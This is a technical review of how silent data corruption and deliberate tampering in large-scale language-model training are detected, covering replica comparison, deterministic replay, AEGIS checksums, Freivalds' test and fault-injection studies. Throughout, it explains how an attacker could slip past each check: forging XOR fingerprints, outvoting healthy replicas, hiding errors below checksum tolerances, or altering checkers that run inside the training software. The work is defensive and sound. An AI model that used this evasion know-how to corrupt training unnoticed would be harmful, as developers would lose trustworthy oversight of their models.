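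The 91 percent detection rate for artificial faults is a better guide to the system's performance than its 100 percent coverage of GPUs that ByteDance had already confirmed as defective. Zheng and colleagues created the artificial faults by changing the inputs or outputs of calculations. They do not explain why 9 percent escaped detection, but some of the changes may have disappeared in rounding before they reached a boundary. They did not choose the changes to evade the system, so an attacker who adapts to it might get more than 9 percent of their changes past it.

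Phase one added less than 4 percent to running time in tests on 128 and 512 GPUs. That figure cannot include the duplicated work, since two halves processing the same data get through only half as much new data as usual. ByteDance typically needs fewer than 100 steps for the comparison, so the total loss is small. A developer who wanted this protection throughout a run would lose half the usual throughput at every step.

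A short comparison can miss a rare fault, just as a short stress test can. If a GPU errs in 0.01 percent of steps, a 100-step comparison has about a 1 percent chance of catching it. In replays, SDCHunter still found GPUs with far lower error rates, perhaps because they failed more often in the production job. An attacker who controls a host would not need a rare fault to avoid being caught, since the host's software might detect the return to a checkpoint and behave correctly until the comparison ended.

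### One healthy replica

SDCHunter relies on at least one of the replicas it compares being healthy. When two disagree, neither has a majority, so it runs a third on spare machines to identify which one is faulty. It can handle several faulty groups at once, provided they do not all produce the same wrong fingerprint. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consensus cannot identify the fault if every replica is corrupted in the same way. They would then turn to machines known to be good and to the vendor's diagnostics. They consider this unlikely because GPU defects are rare and independent.

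This assumption is sound for worn chips, but it fails when shared software corrupts every replica in the same way, and SDCHunter then finds no mismatch. The engineers would still have to explain the original anomaly, if there was one, and because the replicas agreed, they would be more inclined to look for a software bug. That might lead them to the tampering, or they might blame the model's design or the data.

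Known-good machines are a useful fallback only if they do not run the altered software. The vendor's diagnostics test only the chip, not the software.

An attacker who controls only a few hosts is in a weaker position, but could still exploit majority voting. If two of three replicas each contain a compromised host and both hosts introduce the same error, the correct replica is outvoted. The system would then remove healthy machines and resume training on the compromised ones. Accidental faults are very unlikely to match in this way, but whether an attacker could arrange it depends on how many hosts they control and whether those include the spare machines. Choosing the spares at random from a pool that the training job's administrators do not manage would make the attack harder.

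*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance system, which has a mode that runs alongside long production jobs without needing an anomaly to trigger it. This mode takes fingerprints at communication boundaries and adds 1 percent or less to running time. It found 21 machines with silent corruption, all of which had passed the vendor's checks before training. ByteDance uses the system together with SDCHunter, so these machines may include some of the 40 GPUs that SDCHunter identified.

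An attacker's simplest defence against SDCHunter is to cause no visible anomaly, but that does not avoid a check that is always on. However, with only 1 percent overhead, OpGuard cannot be running each batch twice, so it must compare values that the job already holds or sends in more than one place. As the table of copies shows, a gradient before averaging is not one of these values. Zheng and colleagues hope to calculate their own fingerprints with almost no overhead by doing so while data moves between machines. Even then, a comparison before averaging would need a second calculation of the same batch.

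### References from outside the run

If every replica may share an error, they need to be compared with a reference that does not have it. Researchers who study silent corruption set up such a reference in advance, so they know which machine is healthy. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compares defective machines with healthy ones on single parts of the model, on one optimizer step and over longer periods of training. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2026), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, use the same kind of comparison and can attribute any difference to the hardware because the workload is deterministic. A developer who suspects tampering has to find a reference and decide whether to trust it.

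TTrace, a tool that Jiang, Fu and colleagues built, compares a distributed training program with a version that runs on one device. The single-device version doesn't need the code that divides work among GPUs, where many mistakes occur. TTrace gives both programs the same starting parameters and data, runs a single training step, and reassembles the slices from the distributed version so that it can compare complete arrays. It found 11 known bugs in Megatron and related software, and three new ones. In one case it took 54 seconds to expose a bug that shifted the loss by 3 percent only after 4,000 steps, or more than six hours of training.

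The two programs add numbers in different orders, so even correct results differ slightly and TTrace has to allow some difference. To set the allowance, it runs the reference twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, and measures how much the results change. It computes the difference between arrays A and B as ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted caused differences about 100 times larger than rounding did.

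A deliberate error could be much smaller, or affect only a few values. Suppose an array has a million entries of size 1, so ‖A‖ is 1,000, and the tool tolerates a difference of 1 percent. One entry could be wrong by ten times its own size without raising an alarm. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem with real bugs when they tried TTrace on 20 production failures from ByteDance, using a multi-device reference where no single-device version existed. TTrace flagged 11 and missed all those with extremely small corruptions, some of which affected only a few numbers in a gradient.

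TTrace also checks a program before training starts, often with a smaller model. It could expose tampering in the code that distributes the work, which no comparison between replicas would find. It would miss a change to a math library that both programs use, or a change that takes effect only at full scale or after many steps.

OpGuard's debugging mode requires values in the two runs to match bit for bit, rather than agree within a tolerance. It fixes the random choices and the order of arithmetic in both runs, fingerprints the values entering and leaving each main operation, and reports the first mismatch. When Zhou and colleagues removed these controls and allowed differences of up to 10⁻³, the number of failures that OpGuard located exactly fell from 20 to seven. The full version adds 80 to 95 percent to running time, and the version that engineers normally use, which skips some trusted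 operations, adds 25 to 45 percent.

The reference determines what such a comparison can find. In nine of the 20 failures, the reference was another run of the same software. Comparing the two runs exposes faulty chips and timing errors, which vary between runs, but an alteration that always has the same effect would appear in both, so the comparison would miss it. Five comparisons changed a setting, and two used an earlier stable version that differed by about 300 lines of code. The remaining four used a separate training framework that differed by more than 10,000 lines.

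The last four are the most encouraging for detecting sabotage in shared software. They show that two substantially different programs can agree bit for bit until a real difference appears, so a developer could use one to check the other. To evade this check, an attacker would have to alter both programs in the same way or alter something both rely on, such as a GPU library. Comparing a program with an earlier version of itself helps only if that version predates the tampering. A replay on fewer machines can also miss the fault. In one hardware incident, a failure on 1,024 machines did not recur on 512 because the smaller replay left out the faulty machine.

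OpGuard also needs exceptions. When engineers first apply it to a new model, they typically find two to ten harmless mismatches, for example in padding that the model never reads, and write a rule to ignore each one. With those rules in place, Zhou and colleagues had no false alarms in the 20 cases. The rules are reasonable for debugging, but a change in any place they cover will raise no alarm. An insider who could add a rule would not need to defeat the fingerprint, so a developer worried about sabotage should treat changes to the rules as carefully as changes to the training code.

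Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe TrainCheck, which needs no second run. It learns rules from other training programs, such as published examples, and checks whether the current job follows them. One rule is roughly that weights copied across a tensor-parallel group must stay equal, and checking it would have caught the BLOOM bug. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. Because the rules come from elsewhere, tampering with one company's training code would not change them. But the rules describe how a program should behave, and a wrong gradient that passes through all the right steps may break none of them. TrainCheck also collects its evidence by adding code to the training program, so an attacker who controls that program might be able to falsify the evidence.

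### Fingerprints that an attacker could match

All these comparisons except TTrace's save time by relying at least partly on short fingerprints. Accidental errors almost never leave a good fingerprint unchanged. OpGuard divides an array into 32-bit pieces and combines them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Flipping any single bit changes the result. In tests with corrupted arrays, the XOR fingerprint changed after one or two rows, while a simple sum often took tens or hundreds to change. Under random corruption, the fingerprint has a 1 in 2³² chance of staying the same, or about one in four billion.

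These odds do not apply to an attacker who chooses the error. Zhou and colleagues point out that XOR is not a cryptographic hash and misses some changes entirely, such as swapping two rows or making the same change twice. They ran into the second problem by accident in a model with two identical tables of word vectors, whose contributions cancelled out. An attacker with millions of numbers to alter would have many ways to make changes that cancel. Zheng and colleagues say they designed SDCHunter's hash so that partial results can be combined in any grouping, which is convenient for distributed work but does not protect against a deliberate match.

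This weakness is easier to fix than a missing copy. A developer could use a cryptographic hash, or mix into each fingerprint a secret random value that the suspect host learns only after it has sent its data. Zhou and colleagues prefer XOR because a stronger hash would take more computation, forcing them to check fewer places or disturb the run more. That choice makes sense for catching bugs and failing chips, but against sabotage, it may be better to run fewer checks with fingerprints that nobody can forge.

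Even an unforgeable fingerprint only shows that two things are the same. Megatron can record a SHA-256 hash, a standard cryptographic fingerprint, for every file in a checkpoint and verify the files later, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.validation* documentation. This would expose a change to a saved file, unless the attacker could also replace the recorded hashes. If the parameter was already 4.89 when Megatron saved the checkpoint, the hash will only confirm that the value hasn't changed since then.

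## Replay and arithmetic checks built into training

In an ordinary run, only one machine or group of machines computes the gradient for a given batch, so comparing replicas cannot show whether that gradient is correct. A developer can instead repeat the step and compare the bits, or test whether the result satisfies an equation that holds for every correct result. How well either method works depends on how much results vary between runs on healthy hardware, because a check that has to tolerate some variation can also miss an error of the same size.

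### Why healthy machines disagree

Most numbers in training are floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each addition. The order of addition can therefore change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1,000 − 1,000 + 0.4 gives 0.4 when added from left to right. If the machine adds −1,000 and 0.4 first, it rounds −999.6 to −1,000, and the total is 0.

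A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and if each thread adds its part whenever it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run. Zheng and colleagues repeated one such operation, which adds values into chosen positions of an array, and got different outputs from the same inputs. The library that combines gradients across machines may arrange them in a ring or a tree, depending on the connections it finds, so a failed network card can change the order of addition across the whole cluster. Software may also autotune, timing several versions of a kernel and keeping the fastest, and each version can add in a different order.

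Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. An engineer who reran a suspicious job on a smaller cluster and compared only the losses could easily mistake the effect of cluster size for a hardware fault, or miss a fault because of it.

ByteDance removes the variation by turning off autotuning, fixing the method and number of channels for each communication step, and rewriting kernels whose results depend on which thread finishes first. Training still uses random choices, such as the order of the data, but the system records or regenerates them so that a replay uses the same ones. ByteDance keeps these settings on during production training because a replay with different kernels would not repeat the original calculation. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70 percent.

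Other developers take similar measures. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on tens of thousands of accelerators. Every computation and communication operation was deterministic, so rerunning any step gave exactly the same loss. The developers also used idle phases of the computation to look for silent corruption.

The main benefit of determinism for a defender is that comparing two runs requires no tolerance. If the runs should match exactly, even a difference in the last bit is evidence of a fault.

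### Repeating a step at Google and ByteDance

When Google trained its first Gemini models, it used deterministic replay to isolate wrong calculations, scanned idle machines and kept spares ready, according to *Gemini*. Finding a bad machine could still take many hours on earlier large runs. Training stopped during the search, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt. To avoid this delay, Google replayed suspicious steps immediately when training *Gemini 2.5*.

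Only 6 percent of those replays found real corruption, so Google accepted about 16 false alarms for each real fault. That suggests the alarms were fairly sensitive, which helps against sabotage because an error has less room to look normal. An attacker who knew the alarm limits could still try to stay inside them. Zheng and colleagues note that Google has not disclosed the details of its implementation.

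Replaying a computation can expose an error that has already stopped if the system saved checksums from the original pass, because the correct results from the replay won't match them. An attacker who induces a fault and removes it before anyone tests the chip therefore loses some of their advantage. An attacker who controls the host could make the replay produce the same wrong result, but replaying the work on an honest host would expose the error.

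ByteDance's ByteRobust system, described by Wan and colleagues, uses replay as a last resort. It first tries hardware tests, a restart, and a return to earlier code. If training still fails, it runs a "dual-phase replay" to search for the faulty machine. The replay uses fewer layers and fewer replicas than the original job but keeps the same tensor and pipeline layout, since changing it might prevent the fault from recurring.

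Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines and replays the job on each group. The group containing machines 12 to 15 fails. ByteRobust then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group containing machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

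The method assumes that the failure will recur during the replays and that only one machine is faulty. Wan and colleagues say a single faulty machine is typical of SDC incidents, but neither assumption might hold for an attack. A compromised host could behave correctly during the replay, and if two compromised hosts misbehaved in different phases, the overlap could point to a healthy machine. ByteRobust needed dual-phase replay for only 1.23 percent of failures in the 19 large jobs that Wan and colleagues examined.

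Replay has a more basic weakness against altered software, because it reproduces the same wrong bits and the two runs match. The more thoroughly engineers have removed other sources of variation, the more convincing that match will look.

ByteDance's engineers often change the code during a long training run. Restarts to adjust code or data made up 17.3 percent of all the training incidents that Wan and colleagues recorded over three months. As part of their routine, engineers may go back several steps after such a restart and check that the new code gives exactly the same losses as the old code. Unlike an ordinary replay, this compares two versions of the software, so it could catch tampering that arrived with an update and took effect immediately. It would miss tampering that was already in the old version or that started later, and it is of little use when the update is supposed to change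 the numbers.

### How AEGIS checks a run while it trains

AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues built at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attaches "sensors" to selected calculations, saves a little evidence when something looks wrong, and confirms the error later.

For matrix multiplication, the sensor uses the row-sum identity C**1** = A(B**1**), where C = AB and **1** is a column of ones. Rounding in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, can hide a real error. But the chips add up the products in float32, a more precise 32-bit format, and AEGIS computes its checksum from those values before the final rounding to bfloat16.

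Lei and colleagues compared the float32 and bfloat16 checks by injecting errors of different sizes. When errors were as large as the typical float32 checksum difference on healthy hardware, the float32 check caught 98 percent of them and the bfloat16 check caught none. The bfloat16 check reached similar detection rates only when errors were about 10,000 times larger, and it never located a real fault in production.

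A second identity covers attention. For each word, the model calculates a row of weights that sum to 1. If P is the matrix of these weights, dO is the gradient arriving from the next operation and dV is the gradient passed back to the values that attention combined, then dV = PᵀdO. Adding up the rows of dV gives

**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO,

because P**1** = **1**. The column sums of dV and dO should therefore match.

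For example, if two words have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8), and dO is (1, 2), then dV is (1.1, 1.9), and both gradients sum to 3. If a fault changes 0.7 to 0.9, dV becomes (1.3, 1.9), which sums to 3.2, and the sensor detects the mismatch. The check also covers several earlier calculations, because the backward pass rebuilds the weights from scores and a normalizing value saved in the forward pass. An error in only one of these usually stops the weights from summing to 1.

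AEGIS also compares fingerprints of activations, the intermediate values that many systems compute twice to save memory. It fingerprints only the last result in a chain of recomputed operations, because an error earlier in the chain should carry through to the end. In one case, a faulty memory chip changed one bit of a number saved during the forward pass. The memory's error correction did not detect the change, but the fingerprints differed.

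AEGIS adjusts its threshold for checksum differences during training. When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS raises it, for example by doubling it, and lowers it again after a quiet period. It queues each suspicious multiplication along with the part that had the largest discrepancy, usually one row of A and the corresponding row of C. While a GPU waits for data from another pipeline stage, it recomputes that part and compares the bits. AEGIS reserves a short period at the end of each training step for checks that did not fit into these waits. Because it confirms suspected errors later by recomputing, AEGIS can use sensitive sensors without reporting every rounding difference as a fault.

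Some differences may be too small to enter the queue. AEGIS also compares checksum differences across replicas after each step and issues a warning if one is far outside the usual range, for example a million times the 90th percentile. It issued 21 warnings, and Lei and colleagues traced 11 of them to GPUs with reproducible faults. Three others came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common.

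AEGIS found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, only three of which showed up as training failures, such as an invalid loss. Fingerprints caught 12 of the 18, and the checksums and their outlier warnings caught the other six. The split is partly due to ByteDance running the checksum sensors on only a sample of calculations to keep the total slowdown below 1 percent. In a separate test on eight faulty machines, the methods caught all eight only in combination.

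This is strong evidence that arithmetic checks find accidental faults that monitoring misses. Lei and colleagues found one further case by other methods, such as repeating whole training jobs. It lay outside the main part of the model, where AEGIS had no sensors. AEGIS also had no sensors on standalone element-by-element operations, so an attacker who knew the coverage could try to place an error there. None of the tests included errors chosen to avoid the sensors.

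### Errors that a public checksum cannot see

A row checksum compares the sum of each row in the matrix a machine returns with the sum of that row in the correct product. It can't detect errors that leave every row sum unchanged, such as adding 5 to one entry and subtracting 5 from another in the same row.

Using column sums as well catches that example but still leaves gaps. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give a small one. If the correct product is

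| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Column sum | 12 | 12 | 24 |

then swapping the two columns gives rows of (6, 5) and (6, 7). Every row and column sum remains the same, although all the entries have changed.

The checks miss more possible errors as the matrix grows. An n × n product has n² entries, but its row and column sums impose only 2n − 1 independent constraints. For n = 4,096, that is 8,191 constraints on almost 16.8 million entries. An accidental fault is unlikely to produce an error that the checks miss, apart from special cases such as the swapped columns, which Ji and colleagues say can result from a memory addressing fault. Someone who can choose the error can pick one that the checks miss.

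The attention identity can similarly miss a fault. If a fault changes the weights (0.7, 0.3) in the earlier example to (0.6, 0.4), they still sum to 1. The gradient dV becomes (1.0, 2.0) instead of (1.1, 1.9), but its total is still 3, so the sensor does not detect the fault. AEGIS's fingerprints might catch this if the two passes differed, but not if the same alteration affected both.

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) tried to detect attackers who flip bits in a finished model's stored weights. They observed that a plain sum of the weights misses two flips that cancel out, and that an attacker could choose such pairs on purpose. Their defense uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, and also keeps the grouping of the weights secret.

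*SANAI* (2026) measures how much secrecy can strengthen an error-correcting code that protects the stored weights of a small language model. An attacker who knew the code's layout needed about 600 errors to do as much damage as 26 flipped bits did to an unprotected model. When the layout depended on a secret key that the attacker lacked, the code repaired the damage at every level tested, up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who had the key could defeat the code again. The experiments covered stored weights, which should not change, whereas training changes the weights at every step. They support the general point that a check can withstand an attacker who knows its design but not its key.

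Hardware designers use randomness in the same way. *TPAD* (2015), a method for detecting malicious circuits hidden in chips, chooses its error-detecting code at random. For a fully random code with r check bits, the chance of missing any given error is 0.5ʳ, or about one in a thousand with ten bits.

### A random vector chosen after the answer

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test for matrix multiplication with a proven limit on how often it misses a wrong product. The checker replaces the column of ones with a random vector **r**, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether A(B**r**) = C**r**, which always holds if C = AB.

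Now suppose that C is wrong, and let D = AB − C. At least one entry of D is not zero. Call it Dⱼₖ, in row j and column k. The wrong product passes only if every row of D**r** is zero, including row j, which is

(D**r**)ⱼ = Dⱼₖrₖ + s,

where s is the contribution from all the other entries of **r**. Imagine that the checker has drawn those other entries and has only rₖ left to draw. The value of s is now fixed. If rₖ is 0, the row equals s. If rₖ is 1, it equals s + Dⱼₖ. These two values differ because Dⱼₖ is not zero, so at most one of them can be zero. Each value of rₖ has probability 1/2, and the wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2.

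With k independent random vectors, the chance that a wrong product passes every test is at most 2⁻ᵏ, so twenty vectors bring it below one in a million. For n × n matrices, each test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or about 3n² arithmetic steps, compared with n³ for repeating the product in the usual way. When n = 4,096, one test needs about 0.07 percent of the original arithmetic.

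Drawing the random numbers from a larger set makes the test stronger. *Maverick* (2026), a system for checking the work of an untrusted server, uses arithmetic in a finite field, such as whole numbers modulo a prime p. If each entry of **r** can take p values, only one value of rₖ can make row j zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near two billion, a single vector is enough for most purposes.

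The derivation holds whatever the cause of D, whether a worn circuit produced it or someone chose it carefully, because the probability comes from the checker's random draw. An ordinary row checksum is the same test with **r** fixed at all ones instead of drawn at random, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

The attacker must therefore commit to an answer before learning **r**. Someone who already knows **r** can choose an error E with E**r** = 0, just as they can choose rows that sum to zero. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) fixes all three matrices before the check begins and draws a fresh vector for each round. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) goes further in its design for an optional check, where the verifier records the exact inputs and freezes the claimed product before drawing secret vectors. The verifier then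 uses only the frozen copy, so the attacker can't swap in another matrix after the test passes.

The check's reliability also depends on how the random vector is chosen. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) extends the proof to vectors that are not uniformly distributed, but the guarantee is weaker when some values are much more likely than others. If an attacker could make each entry 0 with 99 percent probability, the argument above would guarantee only a 1 percent chance of detection. Reusing a secret vector is also risky if the attacker learns which answers passed, since each result reveals something about the vector.

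### What rounding leaves open

Freivalds' limit holds for exact arithmetic, which training does not use. Even on healthy hardware, rounding makes A(B**r**) and C**r** differ slightly, so the checker has to accept differences up to some tolerance ε, and an attacker can aim for errors below it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs for language model output, treats its floating-point version of the test only as a diagnostic.

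Ji and colleagues adapted the test to floating-point numbers by drawing the entries of **r** from a normal distribution. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to check an untrusted GPU. The probability that a wrong product passes is at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the largest row of the error matrix (the square root of the sum of the row's squared entries). The table shows this limit for errors of different sizes.

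| Error size σ compared with tolerance ε | Limit on passing one test | Limit on passing five independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Equal | 68% | 15% |
| Ten times | 8% | 0.0003% |
| One hundred times | 0.8% | Less than one in a billion |

Several tests together will almost certainly catch a large error, but an error well below the tolerance passes nearly every time, and secrecy doesn't help catch it. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, from runs on honest GPUs and accept anything inside it as normal numerical variation. They point out that language models often tolerate small losses of precision. This argument is reasonable for a finished model answering one question but weaker for training, where each update affects all later ones. A deliberate error could also push in the same direction at every step, whereas rounding errors tend to cancel out.

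Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured how much error a checksum can miss at a realistic tolerance. He multiplied 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16 on one GPU model and set the checksum's threshold to give about one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the results. The checksum caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale, and none of 600 samples with flips in the three lowest bits. In a separate check of 50 samples, low-bit flips changed the largest affected number by 0.4 to 3 percent. Flipping four such bits instead of one did not make detection more likely.

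These results probably understate what AEGIS can detect, since Khosla computed his checksum from the rounded bfloat16 output. But more precision does not fully solve the problem. Khosla cites earlier experiments by Ma and colleagues on machines withdrawn for silent corruption, in which a float32 checksum failed to flag 14 of 15 bad machines. Ma and colleagues attributed this to errors that were small compared with the matrices. If accidental errors can fall below the threshold on real hardware, an attacker who knows the threshold should be able to keep errors below it more reliably.

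Bit-for-bit comparison needs no error tolerance, but AEGIS uses it only to confirm errors in multiplications that a less exact checksum has flagged. Comparing a random sample of all multiplications as well could also catch errors too small to exceed the checksum's threshold.

### Checks that run inside the software they check

Lei and colleagues built AEGIS into ByteDance's version of Megatron, the training library, so it can read the float32 values inside each calculation and use the idle moments between calculations. But someone who can alter the library may also be able to alter AEGIS. The altered software could report matching fingerprints or leave a suspicious calculation out of the queue, and a better checksum would not prevent either.

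AEGIS caught one software fault by accident. A bug made the training framework read invalid data and write outside the intended area of memory, so the fingerprints from the two passes did not match. Tampering careless enough to cause similar errors might be caught the same way.

Chen and colleagues keep the check out of the attacker's reach by running it inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. The random vectors stay inside it, and the GPU returns its results to the protected code, which checks them before accepting them. They also devised a test for exponentials, which Freivalds' method can't check because it works only for linear operations. Their test takes the logarithms of the GPU's answers, combines them using secret whole-number weights, and compares the total with the same combination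 of the inputs.

This design shows that the checker does not have to trust the GPU. But Chen and colleagues tested it on finished models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with a single GPU. They assume that nobody can break into the protected environment or read its secrets through side channels such as timing. A training run would also need to protect the backward pass, the optimizer and the communication among thousands of machines.

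Even if an attacker cannot tamper with it, Freivalds' test shows only that C is the product of A and B. It does not show that A and B are the matrices the training program should have used. Every product can pass even if altered software feeds in the wrong data or doubles a gradient after a correct multiplication. The verifier in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* addresses part of this problem by tying the inputs to recorded originals. In training, such records would have to cover every step from each batch of data to the final update. Otherwise, a software attacker could alter an unrecorded step without touching the multiplications.

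Random sampling can reduce the computation this protection requires. AEGIS already checks each covered operation with a set probability to save time. Suppose a trusted machine chose 1 percent of all calculations for exact repetition, but only after the training machines had committed to their results. The chance of catching at least one corrupted calculation would be 99.3 percent if an attack had to corrupt 500, but under 10 percent if ten were enough. These figures assume that repetition always exposes the error and that the attacker can't predict the choice. Sampling is therefore best suited to attacks that need many small errors, which are also the errors most likely to go undetected by checks that allow a tolerance.

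The repetition would expose altered software only if it ran on an unaltered system. A developer could build a second copy of the training software from reviewed source code, using different tools and administrators, and use it to replay the sampled steps on independent machines. With the same kernels and order of addition, the results should match bit for bit. This would catch tampering with the installed software or with the tools that built it, as long as the second copy did not share them. It would not catch a malicious change that reviewers missed in the source code, because both copies would contain it. Catching that would require a separately written program, as in some of OpGuard's comparisons.

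## Fault-injection experiments on whether monitoring notices slow degradation

A wrong result that passes the checks on individual calculations may still show up in signals used to monitor training health, such as the loss or the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). Monitoring these signals takes almost no extra computation, and they can respond to damage from any cause, including altered software that would produce the same wrong bits in a replay.

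Several groups have introduced faults into small training runs, or trained models on machines with real defects, to see how the faults affect the model and whether the usual signals reveal the effects. None of these experiments included an attacker trying to stay hidden, though some resemble that situation more than others.

### Simulated chip defects

For *LLM-PRISM*, researchers at NVIDIA, the University of Rochester and Duke University carried out 7,664 complete training runs, each with one simulated hardware defect. They forced individual points in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to stay at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing flaw or wear might. This gave them more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output that the chip's own protections had missed. They then used these patterns to corrupt numbers on one of the 16 GPUs training small GPT-2 models with 124 million or 355 million parameters.

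Their main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Healthy runs of the smaller model had a perplexity of about 28.5, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28.5 equally likely pieces of text. Healthy runs differed from one another by up to 1 percent, so the researchers counted a faulty run as unchanged if it ended within 1 percent of the healthy baseline. Between 57 and 76 percent of runs met that standard, depending on the model and number format. The smaller model's results were:

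| Number format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A saboteur who wants the developer to accept a worse model needs the run to finish with higher perplexity. This was the least common outcome of the injected faults in every number format. It almost never happened in FP8, whose narrow range meant that faults usually either did nothing or produced invalid numbers. The narrow range gives little protection against a saboteur who can choose the corrupted value, because they can pick one within it.

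Faults in up to one step in 100 had no measurable effect on perplexity, and damage appeared only when at least one step in 20 was faulty. Even when the GPU was faulty at every step, the median FP16 run ended with a perplexity of 28.58, almost exactly the healthy value. But the 95th percentile was 192, so a minority of these runs produced very poor models.

The harm also depended on where the error occurred. Errors in weight gradients did little harm, while errors in the forward pass, or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another, did much more. *LLM-PRISM* attributes the difference partly to averaging, which dilutes a bad weight gradient. In a data-parallel run, however, averaging dilutes the other errors as well. A more likely reason is that an error in a weight gradient stays in that gradient, while errors in values passed between layers spread to the gradients of many layers.

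Some damaged runs crashed or had obvious spikes. In others, the loss settled above its healthy level without ever becoming an invalid number. *LLM-PRISM* labels this "silent degradation", but "silent" means only that the automatic check for invalid numbers did not catch it. Some surviving FP16 runs had a perplexity about 600 percent above the baseline, which a developer with even a rough idea of what to expect would have noticed.

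Runs with "gradual drift" are more worrying because their loss curves looked the same as a healthy run's. Models from drifting runs, and from runs that had spiked and recovered, scored lower than healthy models on two further tests, even though their perplexity was close to normal. The tests, given only to the larger model, were filling in missing words in children's stories and working out what a pronoun refers to. These results are the most direct evidence in these experiments that a fault can do harm the loss doesn't reveal. They come from one small model, though, and the pronoun test has only a few hundred questions, so small differences on it could be due to chance.

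### Real defective machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma and colleagues paired each of their 15 defective machines with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. Each model ran on a single machine, so no healthy replicas diluted the errors.

Even without dilution, the largest gradient error on the worst machine was only 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient. Pre-training loss curves were nearly identical on all the machines, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those of the healthy models. One machine matched its healthy counterpart for about 450 steps, then its weights began to diverge quickly once an error occurred.

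The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error can push training onto a different path, after which the shape of the loss surface causes the two models to move further apart. If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of harm. This would also apply to *LLM-PRISM*, where the weights of faulty runs likewise moved steadily away from the baseline.

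Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model by training it further on particular tasks. Most of the models fine-tuned on faulty machines were about as accurate as those from a healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had been reordered. On one science test, the model from the machine with the worst gradient errors scored 87.1 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the model from the healthy machine.

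The one serious exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model got every answer wrong on that task. Two other machines had similar spikes earlier, and their models recovered. An accidental fault is unlikely to occur in the last few steps, but an attacker could choose to cause one then. Here, though, the developer would have seen both the spike and the score of zero.

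### How often the usual signals raise an alarm

Zheng and colleagues measured detection at ByteDance by changing the inputs or outputs of calculations during training. Monitoring the loss caught 16 percent of these faults, on average 127 steps after they began, and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17 percent, after 109 steps. Checking the optimizer's running averages against calculated limits caught 33 percent, after 25 steps, while SDCHunter caught 91 percent by comparing replicas.

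Detection rates were somewhat higher on ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. The loss and gradient norm exposed 25 percent of them, and the optimizer check exposed 50 percent.

Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of the missed faults made the model worse, and many may have done nothing, so 84 percent cannot be taken as the share of harmful faults that escape loss monitoring. They also do not give the alarm limits or the false-alarm rate. Tighter limits would presumably catch more faults but cause more interruptions.

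In another ByteDance test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10 percent of the values in the model's calculations by either 1 or 10 percent, then compared the loss with that of an unmodified run. The difference was below 0.1, or 5 percent of the loss, at first and became harder to see over the next 6,000 steps. Training may have compensated for the errors, or ordinary fluctuation may have hidden the damage, and the loss alone can't show which happened. An engineer monitoring a real run would also have no unmodified run for comparison.

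A rare fault may also leave the loss unchanged. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times under identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run had a different loss.

Altenbernd and colleagues designed an alarm for faults that matter. It tracks the size of the changes the optimizer makes to the parameters. If R is the typical size of the update in whichever group of parameters is changing most, the alarm goes off when

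ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average such change during early training, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. A larger jump in the gradient norm lowers the limit. Any invalid or infinite gradient norm also triggers the alarm.

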